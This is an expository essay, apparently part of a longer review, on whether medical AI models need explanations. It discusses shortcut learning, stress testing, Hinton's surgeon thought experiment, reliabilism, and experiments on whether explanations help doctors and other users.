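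Developers can reduce the problem once they know about it. The same review describes a method that cut the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for identifying the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. In November 2026, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reported that extra training made every model tested more robust across hospitals.

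Shortcuts can come from the tumour itself as well as from the hospital. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson, Tejpar and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict a tumour's molecular features from its appearance. According to CLP Magazine, the study covered more than 8,000 patient samples and four types of cancer. A model meant to detect one mutation may instead respond to another abnormality that often accompanies it. Accuracy therefore varied a great deal depending on which other abnormalities a patient had. For several predictions, the models added little to what a pathologist could already infer from routine features such as the tumour's grade.

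### Would better tests have been enough?

Researchers found most of these faults by testing, which supports the view that thorough testing can replace explanation. Zech and colleagues scored each hospital separately, and Dawood and colleagues compared patients with different combinations of abnormalities. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* even found shortcuts without examining a diagnostic model. Its detectors test for specific differences between a dataset's positive and negative images. They found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

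D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test. Developers can score different groups separately, such as patients with different skin types. They can test the model on a new kind of data, such as images from another camera. They can also change one detail of an input and check whether the output changes as it should. All three can be done without knowing how the model works internally, but every method of checking a model misses some problems and has other drawbacks.

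| Method | What it can find | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| External validation | Cues that differ between hospitals | Cues that work at every hospital but are still wrong for the task | Labelled data from elsewhere |
| Stress tests | Reliance on a cue that someone suspects | Cues that nobody has suspected or recorded | Extra labels and repeated tests for each new model |
| Monitoring in use | Accuracy that falls as conditions change | Harm that doctors never trace to the model | Patients may suffer before anyone acts |
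| Reading an interpretable model | Odd rules that nobody thought to test for | Bad rules that look plausible | Experts' time and sometimes accuracy |
| Explaining a black box | Possible cues for researchers to test | Cues that people cannot recognise | Specialist work and follow-up experiments |

The asthma rule would have passed several of these checks. Other hospitals probably also treat asthma patients intensively, so external validation might have confirmed the rule. The model would also have scored well on asthma patients alone, because it was right about how many of them died. Monitoring could have revealed the fault, but only after hospitals had started sending these patients home. Researchers couldn't ethically collect better data by withholding intensive care from asthma patients at random.

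The researchers could have caught the problem with a stress test, by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's record and watching the predicted risk fall. With only 46 inputs, they could have tested every one this way, even on the neural network. But the result would have been a list of how each input affects the prediction, which is already a simple explanation, and doctors would still have had to read it to see which effects were wrong.

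That approach is much harder with images, because there is no short list of inputs to change. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a drain. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to detect the drain and miss untreated patients. Testing the network on images from other hospitals may not reveal this, since those hospitals use drains too. Scoring patients with and without drains separately would reveal it, but only if someone had recorded which images show one. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes tracking every possible misleading feature as impractical, partly because hospitals record different information.

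Looking inside the network may help here. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into simpler features, to automate the search for misleading cues in a collection of chest X-rays. They then trained the model to rely less on such cues, and its accuracy on the group it had handled worst rose to the maximum. The team works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

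Explanations can also miss cues. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that networks can use subtle features of medical images that people can't see. A saliency map might highlight the right part of the lung even if the network is responding to an invisible trace of the scanner.

### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that explaining a model is part of evaluating it, not an optional step afterward. Two models may produce the same outputs, one by a sound method and the other by a fragile one. An explanation that distinguishes them measures something the score does not. Lee and colleagues think explanations could help developers repair known faults, detect bad reasoning behind correct answers, and predict failures that no existing test covers.

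They set three conditions for an explanation. It must be falsifiable, so that an experiment could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism each time and on different kinds of data. And it must be predictive, so that researchers can use it to predict what the model will do in cases they have not yet tried.

A program that translates "the doctor" into Spanish must choose a masculine or feminine form. If every doctor in the training text is a man, researchers might find a neuron that makes the program choose the masculine. The neuron might respond to the word "doctor", in which case the program is biased, or to signs that the person is male, in which case it may not be. Researchers can't tell which from the training text, because the word and the signs always occur together there. They need sentences that separate the two, such as one about a female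 doctor.

The explanation is therefore underspecified in the same way as a model, and it needs its own stress test. Lee and colleagues cite an example of this problem in practice. Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature linked to a language model's refusals, but the feature worked only on chat conversations and failed on ordinary web text.

Lee and colleagues judge that none of four common families of interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, yet meets all three conditions. So explanations of black boxes are currently more useful for suggesting what to test than for certifying that a model is safe. The asthma graph is more reliable because it is part of the model, so it shows exactly how asthma changes the risk score for any new patient, although doctors still had to supply the reason.

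## Is tested reliability enough without an explanation?

Since explanations can't yet certify a black box, a hospital may have to decide whether to use a model that it has tested thoroughly but nobody can explain. In 2020 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main developers of modern neural networks, argued for using such a model by asking people to imagine they had cancer and could choose between a human surgeon who cures 80% of patients and an AI surgeon that cures 90% but can't explain how it works. He asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

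Among 1,000 patients, the machine would cure 100 more than the human. Someone who wants to ban the machine must say why an explanation would be worth more to those 100 people than a cure. That is hard to do if the two cure rates hold for the patients who will have the operation.

### How wrong can the test be?

Suppose a share q of future patients differ from those in the test in a way that affects the machine, and that it cures a share r of them. Suppose also that the human surgeon still cures 80% of everybody. The machine's overall cure rate is

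0.9(1 − q) + rq = 0.9 − q(0.9 − r)

This is above 0.8 only while q(0.9 − r) is below 0.1.

| Machine's cure rate with unfamiliar patients (r) | Machine is better overall if unfamiliar patients (q) are fewer than |
|---|---|
| 70% | 50% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 30% | about 17% |
| 0% | about 11% |

The machine can therefore do badly with unfamiliar patients and still be the better choice on average. If q is 20% and r is 50%, the machine cures 82% of all patients, but the unfamiliar ones have a much worse chance than they would with the human surgeon. A hospital that could recognise these patients and send them to the human surgeon would cure 88% overall. Knowing when not to use the machine would then matter more than choosing between the two surgeons. An explanation might provide that knowledge, but so might a careful record of which patients the machine has treated successfully.

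### Evidence about q and r

A randomised trial could establish the two main cure rates. With 100 patients for each surgeon, the standard error of a 10-point difference is 5 points, so the machine's lead could be largely luck. The standard error falls to about 1.6 points with 1,000 patients each.

A hospital could estimate q by comparing its patients' ages, tumour types and earlier treatments with those of the patients in the trial. This comparison can find only recorded differences, and some of those won't affect how well the machine works. To estimate r, researchers need results from the kinds of patients the trial left out. If the machine cured 50 out of 100 such patients, r would probably lie between 40% and 60%, which would put the limit on q between 20% and 33%.

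Researchers can safely collect some of this evidence for models that make predictions. Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* describes a plan by Anna Goldenberg, a scientist at the SickKids Research Institute in Toronto, to test a model that predicts cardiac arrests. The model would receive live patient data without showing doctors its predictions, and her team would compare those predictions with what happened. Researchers can't test a surgeon this way, because the surgeon has to operate on patients before anyone can see the results.

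Both q and r can also change after the trial. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) imagine a model that has learned to diagnose severe cancer in doubtful cases from a district with a toxic factory. This is correct while the factory is open, but if it closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model's diagnoses may lead to unnecessary surgery for people from that district. The hospital may not notice, because a patient who has a harmless tumour removed and stays well looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials can reveal this kind of overtreatment, and if they are right, one trial before approval isn't enough.

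### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London defended black-box models by pointing out that medicine has long relied on treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although it is still uncertain why it works. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard quote these examples in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023) before arguing against him.

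London's argument also relies on cases where doctors' explanations were wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this theory was false. Researchers also had reasons to expect that beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A, would help prevent lung cancer. They stopped a large trial early because people taking it with a form of vitamin A had more lung cancer, and more of them died.

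London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts know the causes well enough to explain why a bridge will stand. Medical knowledge of causes is patchy, so he thinks a well-tested result is often more trustworthy than the theory behind it. He writes that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" without good evidence that some other benefit makes up for the risk a less accurate model poses to patients.

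London does not think the pneumonia model with the asthma rule shows a need for interpretability. He wants regulators to limit each model to the decisions that tests have shown it makes accurately, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Anyone who followed this policy would have avoided the danger without looking inside the model, although in practice the researchers noticed it only because they could read the rule.

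Véliz and colleagues point out that aspirin's mechanism stays the same over time, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. They add that how aspirin works is a fact of nature, whereas how an algorithm works depends on the people who make it. Developers can partly answer this objection by freezing a model after testing, but the patients and scanners it is used with can still change.

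A bigger difference is that drug trials measure what happens to patients, while developers usually test a diagnostic model by checking its outputs against labels on stored data. The drug analogy supports using an unexplained model that has done well in trials with patients, but not one that has only scored well on a held-out test. London accepts this and asks for trials that compare models with standard care.

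Not everyone who favours medical AI would require randomized trials. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, the physician David Naylor, who worked with Hinton on two articles for doctors, lists "the belief that we need randomized trials for everything" among the forces that could slow adoption. He thinks it is unreasonable to test diagnostic and predictive tools the way drugs are tested, although he wants them carefully validated. That may be sensible for a tool whose results doctors can easily check. But someone who takes this view can't also cite aspirin and lithium as precedents for using unexplained tools, because doctors now rely on trials to justify prescribing a drug whose mechanism is unknown.

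### What the explanation is for

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether there is a single "black box problem". She argues that words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability for another purpose, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. If they treat the lack of an interpretation as the problem itself, they may overlook other ways to achieve that purpose.

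A hospital worried that the machine surgeon might discriminate could compare cure rates for different groups of patients, which would be more direct than searching the network for signs of bias. Grote takes a similar approach in *The Allure of Simplicity* but is more cautious. He thinks opacity in medical models is a problem when it threatens one of two purposes: making sure that a model works beyond its original data, or helping doctors and machines decide well together.

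Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, goes further and argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. On this account, trusting a model means expecting it to fulfil a "contract" that specifies the tasks, the kind of data and what counts as success. A hospital's contract might require the machine to cure at least 80% of patients in every age group. People then judge how likely the model is to succeed, given everything they know about its behaviour. Shen argues that for this they need only be able to run the model whenever they like, on inputs they choose. Doctors already trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work.

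Researchers can run a model as often as they like, but to test it they also need to know the correct answers. A radiologist can provide some by labeling another thousand scans, but if checking an answer requires surgery, a hospital can't operate on another thousand people just to learn where its model fails.

Shen accepts that interpretability can reduce the amount of data needed and help when people haven't fully specified what they want. That is a large concession, because people rarely specify everything. Before the pneumonia researchers saw the asthma rule, nobody had thought to require that a model not treat asthma as protective. Krishnan's advice to start from the goal works best when people know all their goals and can measure them. Otherwise, looking at how a model works may be the easiest way to find requirements they missed.

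### Reliability as a reason for belief

Reliabilism is a theory of knowledge which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. For example, people know by looking that it is raining, though most of them couldn't say how their eyes work. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing a diagnosis she can't explain if it comes from a reliable process, even if she feels she has no right to believe it.

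*Grounds for trust* (2019), by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, applied this theory to computer simulations under the name "computational reliabilism". Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extended it to medical AI. Their example is a system that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Medical staff can justifiably trust a dose it recommends if the system is reliable, meaning that most of its results are trustworthy. Four kinds of evidence can show this:

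- Verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core features of a model or is an artifact of a poor simplification.
- A history of successes and failures with similar methods.
- The judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma argue that transparency can't justify a doctor's trust in a program. If a second program explains the first with a heatmap or decision tree, the doctor still needs a reason to think that the explanation is faithful, and the second program may be as opaque as the first. If she needs a third program to explain the second, the same problem arises for the third, and so on without end.

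This warning about post hoc explanations is fair, but it doesn't apply to a short list of rules that makes the prediction itself. The argument also conflicts with reliabilism, because if a good track record can justify trust in an opaque diagnostic program, it can also justify trust in an opaque program that explains diagnoses. Researchers could establish such a record by altering the model and checking whether its outputs change as the explanations imply.

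Véliz and colleagues noticed that Durán and Jongsma seem unsure of their own position, since the same article also calls transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma call their theory "a genuine alternative to transparency". They say their list of evidence is open to additions and that they have not tried to rank its items. That makes the theory flexible, but a doctor also needs to know what to do when the evidence conflicts, for instance when a system has an excellent validation score but experienced colleagues distrust it. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the approach to machine learning across the sciences and includes formal methods, performance metrics and the research cultures in which people build and maintain algorithms.

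Reliability also depends on where people use the system. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A doctor in Copenhagen who relies on the New York record is assuming that the system is about as reliable in her hospital. Reliabilism explains why a good record would justify her belief in a recommendation, but she still has to find out whether the record applies to her patients.

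Durán and Jongsma think that justifying treatment takes more than a justified belief in a prediction. Suppose a reliable model predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. To keep the baby safe, one doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the prediction, and a full explanation of how the model calculated it wouldn't settle which risk to take.

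Véliz and colleagues reply that an opaque system may already have made that kind of choice. If it recommends chemotherapy, the patient can't tell whether it put a longer life ahead of avoiding pain. Durán and Jongsma suggest that systems should offer several ranked treatments, with their risks and side effects, instead of a single recommendation. This would give patients a real choice, though the ranking could still reflect values they don't share.

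### Intellectual debt

The surgeon example involves one machine, but a hospital or a society may come to depend on many. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain raised this problem in a 2019 essay, *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking*. He calls the gap between having an answer that works and knowing why it works "intellectual debt". Using an unexplained answer can be sensible, as it was with aspirin, and scientists may find the mechanism later. But Zittrain worries that machine learning lets people rely on unexplained answers in many places at once, and that these answers will affect one another.

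If doctors know how two drugs work, they can often predict a dangerous interaction. Otherwise, they have to test the combination or wait for patients to fall ill. Twenty drugs make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so testing each drug separately covers very little of what may happen. The same arithmetic applies to twenty models in a hospital. A model that decides which patients go to intensive care changes the records that another model uses to learn to predict deaths. In the surgeon calculation, each new system could raise q for the others after their trials have ended.

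One of Zittrain's examples involves two Amazon sellers who offered the same textbook about flies in 2011. One seller's program set its price slightly below the other's, and the other program set its price about 27% above the first's. The price rose with every round until it passed $23 million. Testing either program alone would not have revealed the problem.

But either program was easy to understand. The sellers failed to foresee the result because neither knew what the other was doing, so understanding each part of a system isn't always enough to predict how the parts will interact. Hospitals can also test the combinations of models they use, and watch for changes when they add one, without being able to explain any of the models. With explanations, they would know which of the 190 pairs to worry about first. The comparison of two surgeons leaves out this benefit, which grows with the number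 of models a hospital uses.

### From an accurate model to a healthier patient

Hatherley and colleagues accept that a less accurate model carries risks, but argue that London's charge of lethal prejudice may also apply to a blanket preference for accuracy, because a diagnosis helps a patient only if somebody acts on it well.

Experts often reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make even a small mistake, and more often when they find the algorithm opaque. Hatherley and colleagues also argue that this reluctance, even if irrational, gives designers a reason to build interpretable models, since patients don't benefit from a system that doctors ignore.

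Suppose that doctors diagnose 80% of cases correctly on their own, a black box 95% and an interpretable model 90%. If doctors follow the black box half the time and otherwise rely on their own judgment, they will be right in 87.5% of cases. If they follow the interpretable model nine times out of ten, they will be right in 89%. These figures assume that doctors choose at random when to follow the model. Doctors do better with the interpretable model here only because they follow it more often.

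Doctors may also have good reasons to prefer an interpretable model. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which some pathologists wanted an AI system only to point out suspicious areas of an image for them to examine. One said the system "doesn't have to be very accurate". For that purpose, knowing why the system picked an area may be more useful than slightly better accuracy.

Hinton's own record shows that comparing performance on a single task can be misleading. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The Decoder reports that he later admitted he had spoken too soon and focused too narrowly on image analysis. He now thinks AI is making radiologists more efficient and accurate instead of replacing them.

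None of this proves that explanations improve care. According to *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, people using models that emphasise explainability seem to become worse at spotting and correcting major errors, possibly because they are overconfident. However, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of doctors and AI more accurate. Hospitals can find out whether a particular model's explanations help by comparing patients' health with and without the explanations.

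Hatherley and colleagues' argument is strong against people who infer better health from a better test score, but weaker against Hinton, because his 90% is a cure rate. It measures what happens to patients, and the machine performs the surgery itself, so no doctor has to accept its advice. Surgeons might refuse to refer patients to it, but a cure rate 10 points higher is a strong reason to change their minds. The cardiologist Eric Topol told Undark that if models do well in real-world trials, there is every reason to bring them into clinics, even if doctors have no idea why they work.

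A hospital also needs more evidence when nobody can catch a model's mistakes in time. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that a doctor may use an unexplained model as a "co-pilot" if she can confirm its suggestion independently, as a writer can accept or reject a correction from a spelling checker. Blackman's 2025 review finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all unexplained medical AI. A machine surgeon would act autonomously, and nobody could check its operation before it happened, so it would need much stronger trial evidence than a program that marks suspicious areas on a scan.

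### Are human decisions any easier to explain?

People who demand an explanation from a machine may be asking for more than a human surgeon can give. Hinton made this point to the University of Toronto by writing a "2" and asking what makes it a 2. People can list some features, he said, but he could show them other 2s without any of those features. He thinks radiologists have the same difficulty explaining how they read a scan.

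The philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues developed the argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They write, as quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, that people are "frequently mistaken about their real (internal) motivations" and good at inventing reasons afterwards. They conclude that it is unfair to demand more from algorithms. People justify their actions to each other by giving their aims and beliefs, not by describing their neurons, and Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithms should take a similar form.

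Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that a double standard is sometimes right, and discuss automated transport as one area where it matters. Suppose a self-driving car speeds up at a stop sign because a few stickers made the sign look like a speed limit. A human driver might explain the same mistake by saying they took the sign for a speed limit, but an engineer who has to prevent the next crash needs to know what in the network made the stickers so misleading. Nobody would ask a human driver for that kind of explanation, because people seldom make this mistake and nobody can rewire them if they do.

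The number of people affected is another reason to ask for more than tested reliability. A surgeon with a blind spot harms some of her own patients, and surgeons trained elsewhere may notice what she misses. If a hundred hospitals use the same model, they will all repeat its mistake, and the copies can't correct each other.

Patients can also talk to a surgeon. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* accepts that the human brain is a black box, but points out that people can question a human decision and explore the parts that matter to them. These conversations are useful even if Zerilli and colleagues are right that stated reasons are often invented. For example, a patient who hears the surgeon's reasons may mention a past reaction to an anaesthetic, and the surgeon may change the plan.

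Shen points out that a model with fixed settings always gives the same output for the same input. Researchers can change one detail, run the model again, and see exactly what difference the change makes. They can't do the same with a surgeon, who remembers the patient. It is therefore reasonable to ask for different kinds of evidence about humans and machines, rather than always asking for more about machines.

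The surgeon calculation unfairly favours the human because it lowers only the machine's cure rate for unfamiliar patients and keeps the human's at 80%. Human surgeons can also do worse with cases unlike those they trained on. If the human cures a share h of the unfamiliar patients, the machine cures more patients overall when q(0.1 + h − r) is below 0.1. With r at 50% and h at 80%, q must be under 25%, as before. If h is only 60%, the machine is better as long as fewer than half of all patients are unfamiliar. A fair trial would therefore test both the human and the machine on unfamiliar patients.

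## Do users and people judged by a system need an explanation?

A trial can show whether a machine surgeon cures more patients than a human does, but most AI systems advise a person, such as a doctor, judge or loan officer, who then makes a decision about somebody else. The person using the system wants to know when to overrule it. The patient, defendant or applicant wants to know the reasons for the decision, and perhaps how to challenge it. Experiments can measure whether explanations help users make better decisions, but whether people have a right to an explanation of decisions about them is a question for philosophers, legislators and courts.

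### Can users spot a model's mistakes?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps users notice when it goes wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants could see its weights, while others saw only its predictions. The two models made the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so differences between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

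The simplest version of the model added $350,000 to an apartment's predicted price for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who saw these weights were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they didn't follow its predictions any more closely than other people did. Following them more closely would have improved their own estimates, because the model was more accurate than they were.

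The experiments also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's predicted price, which made it much too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than people who saw a black box. This happened in both the first experiment, with 1,250 people, and the second, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth.

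In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, some people saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who could see the weights did worse again if they got no warning, but there was no significant difference among people who got one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself.

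These participants were not property experts, and the experiments covered only one kind of model. The weights did help the researchers, who invented the three-bathroom apartment because they could see from the weights that the model would overprice it. Studying a model in advance to find its weaknesses, as the pneumonia researchers did when they found the asthma rule, is a different task from using it on one case after another.

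*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from ordinary models and from deliberately biased ones. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model was using.

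| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, prediction only | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered these explanations obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model, but clinicians mostly kept relying on it.

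With biased models, the heatmaps appeared to raise clinicians' accuracy by about 2 percentage points, but this was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, and even a 7.2-point gain would have left clinicians less accurate than with no AI. The study was an online survey, and doctors on a ward might be more careful or more rushed. But it is strong evidence against relying on heatmaps as a safeguard, because the models' faults were large and the heatmaps showed them.

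### Why agreement can rise without accuracy

Suppose a model chooses between two answers and is right in a share p of cases. A user follows it in a share a of the cases where it is right, and in a share b of the cases where it is wrong. The user's accuracy is then

pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

A good explanation would lead users to follow the model more often when it is right or less often when it is wrong. An explanation that merely makes the model more convincing increases agreement in both cases. If the model is right 84% of the time, following its correct advice 2 percentage points more often adds about 1.7 points to users' accuracy, and following its wrong advice 10 points more often takes away 1.6, so users gain almost nothing. Users already follow most correct advice, so agreement often has more room to grow when the model is wrong.

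If the model is much better than its users, however, an explanation can help even if it only persuades them to accept more of the model's advice, right or wrong. On a yes-or-no question where the model is right 87% of the time, making users 10 points more likely to accept its answer, whether right or wrong, raises their accuracy by 7.4 points. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that most earlier experiments in favour of explanations had used a model much more accurate than its users. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with AI help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time, so they would have done better to copy its answer every time.

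Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a US law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted important words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a logic question.

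On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw the AI's confidence, and 88% when they also saw its explanation. Explanations gave no significant improvement on the other tasks either. Even explanations written by a member of the research team did no better.

On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, opposite effects that can't be seen in the averages. On the book reviews, the explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were easy to spot and people had learned to distrust it. The team also tried an explanation that argued for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its doubtful answers less often, but their overall accuracy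 didn't improve significantly.

Language models can now write fluent explanations, which may make the problem worse. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether students had passed a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw predictions from the language model GPT-4o, and most also saw its explanations, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the styles significantly changed people's accuracy. People followed the model more often with neutral explanations than with none, and much of the increase came from cases where the model was wrong. GPT-4o, released in 2024, is old by the standards of 2026, but Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with newer models' and did not expect very different results.

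### What the combined evidence shows

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison, and the review suggests that researchers might put less effort into them.

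Whether working with an AI improved on the better of the two alone depended heavily on how good people were at the task. In one of the reviewed studies, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. If so, knowledge of the task may protect users from bad advice better than knowledge of the model.

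A follow-up on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers. It found the same main pattern, but this time explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The analysis can't show that the explanations caused the larger gains, because studies with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. Also, if the AI is better than the people it advises, an explanation that only persuades them to follow its advice will still produce a gain over people working alone.

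The same caution applies to some encouraging results from single studies. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training read radiology reports. Among those who would have started with the wrong answer, correct AI advice led 76.4% to the right one without an explanation and 88.9% with one. That helps a patient trying to understand a report, but the AI was right in these cases, so the explanation only had to make its advice more convincing. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found no evidence of a special benefit when the AI was wrong. On those items, participants were right 33.67% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation.

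Other evidence suggests that better explanations could still help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed an experiment on detecting deceptive text and found that all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. It also estimated that explanations could raise accuracy by roughly 10% compared with showing people only the AI's prediction, if they helped people make full use of the information in the text. The format also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians were given a wrong diagnosis with a faulty explanation. They followed the top diagnosis 80.0% of the time when the model listed several possibilities, but followed its diagnosis only 30.4% of the time when it set out its reasoning step by step, about the same as with its standard output.

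### Explanations that barely depend on the model

A user may also trust an explanation that has little to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests for saliency maps.

1. Replace the network's trained parameters with random ones, one layer after another, and make the map again. The network no longer knows anything, so a map that explained what it had learned should change.
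2. Shuffle the labels on the training pictures, so that a picture of a shoe may carry the label "shirt", and train a new network until it has memorised them. It can't have learned what shoes look like, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, failed, as their maps of a bird hardly changed even when every parameter in the network was random. Ordinary GradCAM passed both tests, as did simple gradient maps, which show how much a small change in each pixel would alter the output.

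The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. This helps explain why people found them convincing, since an outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for answering "bird", whatever the network is doing. Some other methods gave maps that still looked right after the researchers had scrambled the network, although their underlying values had changed a great deal.

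Researchers have since disputed the tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a revised version that uses images with several objects, so a map has to highlight the right one. Guided backpropagation passes this version. A method may therefore be informative for some pictures and useless for others, and a doctor looking at a single heatmap cannot tell which kind of picture it is.

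A map can pass the tests without being useful. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many slightly altered copies of an image, passed the shuffled-label test. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps, but the further gain was not significant.

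A saliency map marks the parts of an image that influenced a network's output, but doesn't show what the network detected there. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) tested a more informative kind of explanation, which compares parts of a new image with parts of training images, much as the bird classifier built by Rudin's colleagues does. Ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound scans. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with the model's predictions, and 14.3 days with both predictions and explanations. The improvement from adding explanations was not statistically significant, but a study of only ten people could easily have missed a modest benefit.

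The clinicians became slightly more confident with explanations, but some became less accurate. Those who later called the explanations helpful had tended to improve. Nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew about the clinicians beforehand, including their experience, predicted who would benefit. A hospital would therefore have to test explanations on its own staff, and might find that only some staff should use them.

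### Is there a right to an explanation?

A rejected loan applicant has a different reason from the lender's to want an explanation. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people have a right to an explanation because they have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their own interests to those who make decisions about them. Since the applicant isn't trying to improve the lender's accuracy, experiments on users can't settle whether the lender owes her an explanation.

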